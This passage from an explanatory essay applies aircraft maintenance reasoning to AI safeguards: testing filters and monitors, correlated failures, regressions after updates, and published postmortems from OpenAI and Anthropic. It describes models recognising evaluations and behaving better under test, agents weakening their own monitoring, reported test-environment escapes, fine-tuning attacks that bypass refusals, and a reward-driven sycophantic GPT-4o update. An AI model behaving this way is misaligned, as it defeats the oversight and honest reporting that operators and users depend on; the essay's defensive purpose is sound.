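Staff can make the sample more informative by checking more of the cases where they expect trouble. In the worked example, before the change, a random sample of 200 of the assistant's conversations contains only about 20 of the difficult type, so the estimate of accuracy on that type has a standard error of 11 points. If staff instead check 100 difficult and 100 ordinary conversations, that error falls to about 5 points. The standard error of overall accuracy, calculated by weighting the results by each type's share of traffic, rises from 2.5 to 2.7 points. Staff should still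 choose conversations at random within each type, or the weights will not correct the result.

Airlines found a cheaper source of evidence, which they call opportunity samples. When the General Electric CF6-6 engine was new on the DC-10, the FAA wanted inspections of two sets of parts before it would extend a 1,500-hour limit. Airlines could take those parts from engines already in the workshop for another reason, as long as the parts were old enough to be informative. Similarly, when the appliance company's staff open a conversation to settle a billing dispute, they can also check the assistant's other answers in it. Customers in disputes are not typical, though, so these checks are better for discovering new kinds of failure than for estimating how often failures happen.

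None of this shows what would have happened without an intervention. To find out, operators have to leave a few randomly chosen cases alone. Each month, the data centre could keep ten of its 100 flagged disks in service, with their contents copied elsewhere. If eight of the ten fail, about 80 per cent of the warnings are probably right. Ten disks give only a rough estimate, but 120 disks over a year would narrow it to within about 7 percentage points either way. At that rate, the test would cause eight extra disk failures a month. A lender can do the same by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and treating the losses as the cost of the information.

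Held-out cases are acceptable only when a failure would do little harm, which rules out most of the failures that Nowlan and Heap would prioritize. No company should leave customers who report a smell of gas to an untested assistant to see what happens. But it can have the assistant draft a reply that the software records and never sends, while the customer receives the fixed safety message and is connected to a human. A gas engineer can then mark the drafts.

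## How can operators know that a rarely used safeguard still works?

A safeguard, meaning anything meant to stop harmful behaviour, can fail unnoticed until it is needed. For example, the appliance company's output filter blocks about one reply a month. If it stops working, the staff see an empty list of blocked replies, as they would if there had been nothing to block.

### What an empty log is worth

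If replies containing personal data arrive at random, once a month on average, a working filter has a 37 per cent chance of blocking nothing in a given month and a 5 per cent chance of blocking nothing for three months in a row. The log must therefore stay empty for about three months before it is strong evidence of a fault. By then, a broken filter will have let through about three of these replies.

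The company can shorten that wait for some faults. Nowlan and Heap observe that some hidden functions, like an engine's fire detectors, are active all the time but give no sign when they stop, while others, like its fire extinguisher, do nothing until someone uses them. The filter resembles the detectors, since it reads every reply. If it also counts the replies, staff can learn of a lost connection within the hour, because the count will fall from more than a thousand a day to zero. The switch that takes the assistant offline in an emergency resembles the extinguisher, so somebody has to press it to find out whether it works.

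Hidden failures matter most where safeguards work in layers, because losing one makes a joint failure far more likely. In Nowlan and Heap's example, the chance that two items both fail during a flight is one in 10,000 if both work at take-off, but one in 100 if one has already failed. With three such items, the chance falls to one in a million, but only if all three work at take-off. An operator who doesn't know that an item has failed will still believe the lower figure.

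### How often to test

Operators can check a rarely used safeguard with a failure-finding task. For a filter meant to block customers' addresses, staff plant a reply that contains an invented customer's address and check that the filter blocks it.

Let *T* be the time between tests and *M* the filter's mean time to failure. If *T* is much shorter than *M*, the chance that the filter fails between one test and the next is about T/M. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the filter is then dead for half of it. Multiplying the two gives the share of time for which the filter is dead:

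average unavailability ≈ T / 2M

Suppose the filter fails once in 200 days on average and is tested weekly. Each failure goes unnoticed for an average of 3.5 days, so the filter is not working for about 3.5 / 200, or 1.75 per cent, of the time. A dangerous reply leaks only if the filter is not working, so a company that expects 12 dangerous replies a year can expect about 12 × 0.0175, or 0.21, leaks a year.

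| Time between tests | Share of time the filter is dead | Expected time between leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.5% | 13 months |
| 7 days | 1.75% | 5 years |
| 1 day | 0.25% | 33 years |
| 0.4 days | 0.1% | 83 years |

The company can also rearrange the formula to find the test interval that meets a target unavailability. Tractian's *Failure Finding Interval (FFI)*, a glossary entry from a maintenance company, gives the interval as twice the mean time between failures multiplied by the acceptable unavailability. With a mean time between failures of 200 days and a target of 0.1 per cent, the interval is 2 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.4 days, or a test about every ten hours.

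Nowlan and Heap calculate availability slightly differently. In their example, a hidden function fails once in 2,000 hours on average and mechanics test it every 500 hours. The chance that it survives from one test to the next is 0.78, so they average 1.00 and 0.78 to get an availability of 0.89. The formula above gives 0.875 and an exact calculation gives 0.885, so the formula slightly underestimates availability, which is the safer error. They mention a common goal of 95 per cent availability where the multiple failure would not affect safety. Meeting that goal requires a test every tenth of the mean time to failure, or every 20 days for the filter.

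*M* is the least certain of these numbers. An airline can pool the records of hundreds of identical units, but the appliance company has one filter, which may have lost its connection only twice since launch. If the true mean is 100 days instead of 200, every figure in the table's middle column doubles. Nowlan and Heap advise assuming a failure rate on the high side when the real one is unknown, and Tractian's entry treats the first interval as an estimate to revise as failures accumulate.

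Frequent testing is easy in software because a planted reply costs almost nothing, so the company could send one every ten minutes. The time it takes to respond to a failed test then limits protection. If staff need six hours to repair the filter, and the assistant keeps talking to customers meanwhile, the repairs alone leave it unprotected for 0.25 / 200, or 0.125 per cent, of the time, which exceeds the whole 0.1 per cent target. The assistant should therefore stop, or pass its conversations to people, as soon as a test fails.

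Better still, the company can build the system so that no reply goes out without the filter's approval. If the filter loses its connection, the assistant stops replying, and customers will report it within minutes. Nowlan and Heap describe the same approach in aircraft, where designers use features such as automatic shut-offs to replace a major failure with a minor one. The drawback is an outage about every 200 days. This design also reveals only a filter that has stopped responding. A filter that is still connected but approves everything will appear to work normally.

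A test also has to exercise the whole path. If staff send the planted reply straight to the filter, they will learn that the filter recognises an address, but not that the assistant's replies still pass through it. Staff must then return everything to the way it was before the test. One of Nowlan and Heap's examples, a check of the reading lights in an aircraft cabin, ends by confirming that control has returned to each seat. If an engineer switches the filter into a test mode and forgets to switch it back, the test itself will have disabled the filter.

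### How many passed tests are enough?

Nowlan and Heap write that failure-finding tasks are always effective if the interval between them is short enough. This holds for a device that either works or does not. But a filter built on a classifier always misses some cases, and the share it misses can grow even while it passes the same easy test every ten minutes. If it misses one leak in 20, checking more often that it is switched on will not lower that rate.

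Measuring a small miss rate takes many different tests. If the filter misses a share *p* of leaks, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the upper limit on *p* at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a miss, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses fewer than one leak in 1,000. After 300, it can say only that the rate is below one in 100. A single miss in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

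The rule requires the most tests where a miss would do the most harm. Testers would need three million passes in a row to support a miss rate below one in a million.

It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the filter will meet. Three thousand rewordings of one message containing one address are closer to one test than to 3,000, and repeating them gives no information about other cases. For a safeguard that has rarely faced a real case, nobody knows what a random sample would look like. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

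Harmless replies belong in the test set too, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass all 3,000 tests. If the filter wrongly blocks one reply in 100, at least 100 of the week's 10,000 conversations will probably have a harmless reply blocked, and someone in the company will soon want to loosen the filter.

### When two checks fail together

Adding a second check can reduce the number of tests needed, provided the two checks' misses are unrelated. If each check misses 1 per cent of leaks, both will miss the same leak once in 10,000. Each check then needs only about 300 passed tests in a row, whereas a single check would need 30,000 to support a miss rate of one in 10,000.

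The saving depends on the misses being unrelated. Suppose that each check misses 1 per cent of leaks, and that 10 per cent of those misses have a cause that disables both checks, such as an unusual address format that neither recognises. The chance of a shared miss is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that both miss a leak for unrelated reasons is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total is 0.00108, nearly 11 times the figure if all misses were unrelated. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so improving either check in other respects would hardly help. Adding a third check with the same weakness would hardly help either. The three together would still miss about one leak in 1,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their misses were unrelated.

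AI safeguards can fail together for many reasons. The assistant, the filter and the grader may all run on one provider's model, depend on the same servers or read the same faulty log. Pan and colleagues cited evidence that agents running on the same model tend to fail together. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of agents used internally at the companies that build the most capable models, and notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that relying almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test had become industry practice because there was too much data for people to read themselves (CyberScoop, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier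 AI systems*, 2026).

A company can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same cases. If each check misses 100 of 10,000 cases and the misses are unrelated, both should miss about one of the same cases. Finding 11 shared misses would suggest a common cause as large as the one in the example, and reading those cases might reveal it. The company can then choose a second check that works differently. A rule that compares every address in a reply with the one on the customer's account would not share a language model's blind spots, although both checks would still run on the same server.

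### How AI safeguards weaken

The failures described so far were either faults in the software connecting a filter to the rest of the system or cases the filter could never handle. A safeguard inside the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, can also weaken in ways with no close parallel in a fire extinguisher.

A safeguard that works early in a conversation can fail later on. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model might correctly refer somebody to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI added that the classifiers meant to block such answers had sometimes let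 them through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

A long conversation puts more stress on the safeguard without wearing it down, despite what "degrade" suggests, so a new conversation starts with the safeguard as strong as before. A test set of single messages would miss the weakness however often the operator ran it, because the weakness appears only in longer conversations.

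OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a later update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95 per cent. That figure comes from deliberately hard cases, so it does not mean that one in 20 long conversations goes wrong, but the miss rate could still be far above the one in 1,000 that the company in the example wanted from its filter.

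In 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, which give the model safety-related context it might otherwise overlook. The summaries improved the safe-response score of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. The quality of answers in everyday chats stayed about the same. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. The summaries are a new component with their own hidden function, so an operator would have to test them separately.

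Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can also weaken a safeguard. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that it could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were harmless and nobody intended that effect. Deliberate attempts do more damage. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites findings by Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab in which fine-tuning attacks got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 per cent of cases and of GPT-4o in 57 per cent. Those models are now old, and the rates describe skilled attackers. The 2023 result is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own past conversations. Such a company should repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if the conversations contain nothing objectionable. Mixing examples of proper refusals into the training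 data helps, and fine-tuning does not affect a filter that runs outside the model.

Compression can have a similar effect. Operators make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. In 2024 Hong, Duan and colleagues tested compressed models on a range of measures that included toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models stored at four bits per weight did about as well as the originals, but those stored at three bits, or with half their weights removed, did noticeably worse. A compressed model may still hold an ordinary conversation well, so its everyday accuracy is a poor guide to whether it still refuses the requests it should. A company that rents its model may not know that the provider has compressed it, which is a good reason to run some safety tests on a schedule as well as after known changes.

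### Attackers learn and fires do not

The formula T/2M treats the dangerous event and the state of the safeguard as unrelated. This is reasonable for aircraft, because an engine is no more likely to catch fire when its extinguisher is empty. But people who want to misuse an AI system look for the moment and the wording at which its safeguards are weakest.

Suppose 3,000 passed tests have shown that a filter misses no more than one harmful request in 1,000. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, a person who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and can then repeat the successful request or share it. Operators therefore can't learn much about deliberate misuse from the average miss rate in random use. However, repeated attempts also make such a person easier to detect. An account with dozens of blocked requests in a day is what engineers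 call a potential failure, and staff can suspend it before a request gets through.

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there, and presented it as an argument for updating safeguards continuously. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats a safeguard as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it.

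1. Take a prompt *x* that the operator's policy forbids, a number *n*, and the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could always verify the statement for at least one such prompt. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
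3. That program would be short. It consists of a fixed piece of code and the number *n*, and even a million takes only about 20 bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n*.
4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so some true statements must be beyond the checker.

A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts only up to a set length. These models have a finite number of possible prompts, but there are far too many to test.

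NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, and that "there will always be a way" to make a system disregard its rules. The proof as written does not quite support this conclusion. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of computer programs, and a filter could fail to prove that statement for some prompt yet still recognise the prompt as forbidden. For example, a filter that blocked every message would let no forbidden one through, though it would be useless. The theorem does not establish whether a filter can block everything forbidden and still allow ordinary use.

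Experience supports the conclusion better than the theorem does. A historian and a criminal can ask the same question in the same words, and Vassilev cites research from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on Gödel, is to have testers search constantly for new weaknesses, release updates that close each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. In maintenance terms, the search is a failure-finding task and the updates are small redesigns. Limiting the damage is the easiest part for companies to neglect, although it is the only one that helps against a weakness nobody has found. If the appliance company's order tool could fetch only the logged-in customer's orders, a failed filter would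 expose much less data.

### Tests that go stale

A set of test prompts loses value as people use it, unlike a pressure gauge, which can test the same cylinder in the same way for 20 years. Whenever the filter fails a prompt, somebody adjusts the filter until it passes, so after a few rounds the set covers only problems the company has already fixed. The set also becomes outdated as customers and attackers change, and public prompts may end up in a later model's training data.

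Staff can detect this by adding new cases regularly and scoring them separately. Suppose the filter passes all 500 old tests, which implies a miss rate below 0.6 per cent by the rule of three, but misses four of 50 new ones. Its miss rate on current cases is then around 8 per cent, and the old score mostly reflected the company's work on failures it already knew about. Good new cases can come from real incidents and from testers who have never seen the old set. It helps to keep some cases away from whoever adjusts the filter, so that it can't be tuned to pass them.

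### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a fire extinguisher, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, since a test prompt may look tidier or more contrived than anything a customer would write. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) reports that the best model tested distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test is harmless if the model's behaviour doesn't change, but if it behaves better, its score will be too high.

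Some machines also behave differently when they are being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a model could learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

The rule of three is unreliable when a model can recognise tests, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix this. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 tests and behaves safely in all of those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The testers don't know which 300 those are, or how many there are. They can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations with the personal details removed, and they can check the results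 by reading a random sample of live traffic. If the model refuses less consistently in live traffic than in similar tests, the test score is unreliable.

A model's own refusals and the conduct of agents are much more likely than simple filters to change when somebody is watching. A rule that compares addresses, for example, works the same way whether or not it is observed. This is a reason to keep at least one safeguard that does not depend on a model's cooperation.

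Even methods that work now may stop working. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many ways of monitoring AI are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. It warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

### Checking the monitors themselves

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* treats a monitor as something that can itself fail. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published this voluntary guidance in October 2026. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most writers would use "AI". The guidance followed a summer in which, according to CyberScoop, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems.

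The agencies list ten practices, from preparation to public reporting, and the fourth is to validate and secure monitors. Several of the more detailed recommendations are failure-finding tasks, though they are not labelled as such. The agencies recommend that organisations test their controls with both people and AI before relying on them, and use AI testers only where they could not harm critical systems by overstepping their task. Organisations should also build ways to stop an agent quickly and run drills for detecting, responding to and recovering from an incident. CyberScoop also reports a caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain the models under test, which is relevant to failures with shared causes.

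The guidance assumes that an AI agent may interfere with its own safeguards, which an airline does not need to assume about its equipment. It tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to give each agent access only to what its task requires. AI agents have weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. An operator should therefore run the monitor, and keep its logs and test schedule, under an account that the agent cannot use.

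The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. A shop with a customer-service assistant doesn't need most of these practices, but it can run the drills. Once a quarter, at a quiet hour, a manager could press the emergency switch without warning, time how long the assistant takes to stop, and check whether customers reach a person instead and who answers the alarm.

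Testing a monitor where it already runs does not show whether it is missing elsewhere. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to check six claims, the first of which is that monitors operate everywhere a developer uses its agents internally. The second is that the monitors would detect an agent running without authorisation. They propose that the evaluators work inside the company, and a first pilot with OpenAI is under way. The appliance company might ask whether the filter on its website also checks replies in the phone app that another team launched last month. Three thousand passed tests on the website would not show whether the filter runs in the app.

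Under the October guidance, organisations should also define and score near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents but did not. Near-misses are valuable because the failures that matter most are too rare to count. If two unrelated checks each miss one leak in 100, leaks that only one check catches will be about 200 times as common as leaks that both miss. A company that records every such catch will learn each check's failure rate long before a customer's data gets out. Many systems lose this information because they stop as soon as one check blocks a reply. Running both checks on every reply uses a little more computing, but each catch by one check then also tests the other on a real case.

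## When does an update make a model worse?

Any change to a system, even one meant to improve it, can break something that worked. Nowlan and Heap found that scheduled overhaul often raised the failure rate of complex aircraft equipment, because it introduced many early failures into an otherwise stable system. In software engineering, a regression is a loss of performance caused by a change. Providers and deployers of AI systems risk a regression whenever they replace a model version, rewrite the model's instructions or adjust the servers that run it.

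### Maintenance that causes failures

Overhauling an item can make it fail more often. Suppose an item fails 0.5 times per 1,000 hours whatever its age, and one overhaul in 25 leaves a fault that soon causes a failure. The overhauls prevent no failures, because the item does not wear out. If mechanics overhaul it every 500 hours, the two overhauls in each 1,000 hours add an average of 0.08 failures, which raises the failure rate by 16 per cent.

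The British biologist C. H. Waddington noticed during the Second World War that inspecting aircraft could make them less reliable, while working as a scientific analyst for the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines. Ignizio (2010), in *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness*, uses figures from Waddington's book to plot the repairs that aircraft needed in each ten flying hours after an inspection. Repairs rose soon after the inspection and then settled at roughly six per ten hours, at about the time the next inspection was due. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". He saw no sign that breakdowns became more frequent again after 40 to 50 hours, so the data did not justify inspecting so soon.

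Modern accounts often add a more dramatic figure, such as Ignizio's claim that longer intervals, clearer written procedures and other remedies increased the effective size of the fleet by more than 60 per cent. AOPA's *Quantifying maintenance risk*, a magazine column for private pilots, repeats the figure as a benefit of doing less maintenance. The official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), explains a very similar figure differently. It describes a five-month trial with No. 502 Squadron, which in three of those months beat its own record for flying per aircraft by 61 per cent. The history attributes this largely to better planning of the flying, since the maintenance organisation changed little except that it was always busy. If the popular figure comes from this trial, as seems likely, it does not measure the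 benefit of fewer inspections. Waddington's observation about repairs does not depend on this figure.

*Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance* (Scarpazza and Hutter, 2025) examines US accident records for small private aircraft from 2008 to 2024. Many of these aircraft fly few hours between inspections, so accidents of every kind tend to occur soon after one. To allow for this, the paper compares accidents caused only by the aircraft with accidents caused only by human error, which should not depend on when a mechanic last worked on the engine. In the first hour after an inspection, the risk from the aircraft was 33.8 per cent above average, and it took about 31 flying hours to fall to the average. The samples were modest, with 983 accidents caused by the aircraft and 579 caused by human error, according to AOPA.

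Scarpazza and Hutter name two main causes of failure after maintenance. New parts sometimes fail early, and mechanics sometimes damage healthy parts while taking them apart to check them. An AI update can go wrong in the same ways, because a new component may be faulty and installing it may disturb something else.

### Seven changes in three incidents

The most detailed public accounts of harmful updates come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the servers that ran its Claude models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers changes to its coding tool, Claude Code.

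| Change | Released | Withdrawn or fixed | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April | The whole of ChatGPT's GPT-4o service |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on some Claude servers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | No figure given |
| New code for choosing Claude's next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | No figure given |
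| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Most users kept the new default |
| Deletion of Claude Code's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour |
| Length limits in Claude Code's instructions | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | No figure given |

Only the first of these changes altered a model's weights. The other six affected the software, settings or instructions around a model.

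### The update that flattered

An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

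Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit a job on impulse. A frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the frank reply wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even if neither signal is faulty.

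The update also combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model worse. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this.

In OpenAI's tests, the combined update did well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial was a poor substitute for one that did. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause the problem in training, so it could not be relied on to catch it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

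OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday. By Sunday, its staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users would get it later on Tuesday. OpenAI did not publish how many people were affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

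Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality problems, even when user trials look good. It planned an extra trial stage with volunteers for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

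### Three faults in the servers

Anthropic's first fault in 2025 was a routing error. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse replies. At first the error affected only 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16 per cent.

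About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect many users because each one sends many requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). In practice the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got many bad replies in a row while others noticed nothing, which made their reports seem contradictory.

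The wrong setting, which Anthropic introduced on 25 August, occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or make obvious syntax errors in code.

The remaining fault is the most like those in Waddington's aircraft, because it came from a repair. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software picks one of the more likely tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove what they thought was the root cause, and took out the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. With the workaround gone, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors could depend on unrelated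 details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation at first, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Trial releases to small groups of users had also missed them. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes.

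The company has since developed tests that tell working software from broken software more reliably, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The changes of spring 2026 caused problems in Claude Code and two related products, but not for companies that used the same models through Anthropic's API.

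Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to have frozen, so in March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and after 34 days the company reversed the change. The software had worked as its designers intended, but this counts as a failure in RCM because the users' requirements set the standard.

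The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in a temporary store. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

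Human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and trial use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They later asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

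The third change added a line to the model's written instructions. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no drop in performance. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests while removing the instructions line by line, and on one test the new line lowered the results of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 per cent. They withdrew the line four days after its release.

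Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, and took nearly seven weeks to fix everything. It now plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever somebody changes the instructions. Changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work will go out gradually, with a waiting period. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), an article for software managers, criticised the company for leaving users to assume that the problem was their own, and argued that they needed information during the incident instead of several weeks later. This criticism is fair for the bug, but Anthropic had explained the lower default in a message inside the program.

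### Why small losses escape notice

A loss of a few percentage points is hard to see in a test because scores also vary by chance. Suppose an old version completes 80 per cent of tasks and a new one 77 per cent. The testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. They also accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random tasks, the number of tasks each needs is:

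n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. With only 300 tasks per version, the testers would detect the fall about one time in seven. They would need about 11,500 tasks per version to detect a fall half as large, from 80 to 78.5 per cent. At 10,000 conversations a week, even this smaller fall means 150 more failures.

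Running many test sets also makes false alarms more likely. If a provider runs 20 test sets, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one shows a loss when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A team that knows this may dismiss a single bad result, but that was all the evidence Anthropic reported against its length limits. It is sensible to repeat the test with new tasks, since a false alarm will probably not recur.

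Small losses can also build up. Ten updates that each lower a system's score by half a percentage point would take it from 80 to 75 per cent, and comparing each version with the one before might never reveal the decline. Testers should therefore also compare new versions with a much older one.

Testers can save a lot of work by giving both versions the same tasks, because only the tasks on which the versions differ affect the comparison. Suppose that on 5 per cent of all tasks the old version succeeds and the new one fails, and that on 2 per cent the reverse happens. The net loss is 3 percentage points, and about 600 tasks are enough to detect it. The saving is smaller if each version's results vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

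### Newly broken cases

Machine-learning researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. An average score hides these cases when improvements elsewhere offset them. If an update to the appliance company's assistant corrects 3 per cent of answers and breaks 2 per cent, accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, but 200 customers a week now get wrong answers to questions the assistant used to answer correctly. Customers and staff who had learned to trust those answers have no reason to start checking them.

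The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT provides an extreme case. When asked to classify primes and composites without small factors, GPT-4's March version nearly always answered "prime" and its June version nearly always answered "composite". Both would have scored about 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, so a company that looked only at the average would have missed that nearly every answer had changed.

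An average also gives every case the same weight. The 2 per cent of answers that broke might all be about the colour of a toaster, or they might include the advice about a smell of gas. Staff have to read them to find out. If an update breaks 5 per cent of 600 shared tasks, they have only 30 answers to read, which takes an afternoon. They can then decide whether any is serious enough to stop the release, regardless of the average.

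### What would have caught these faults?

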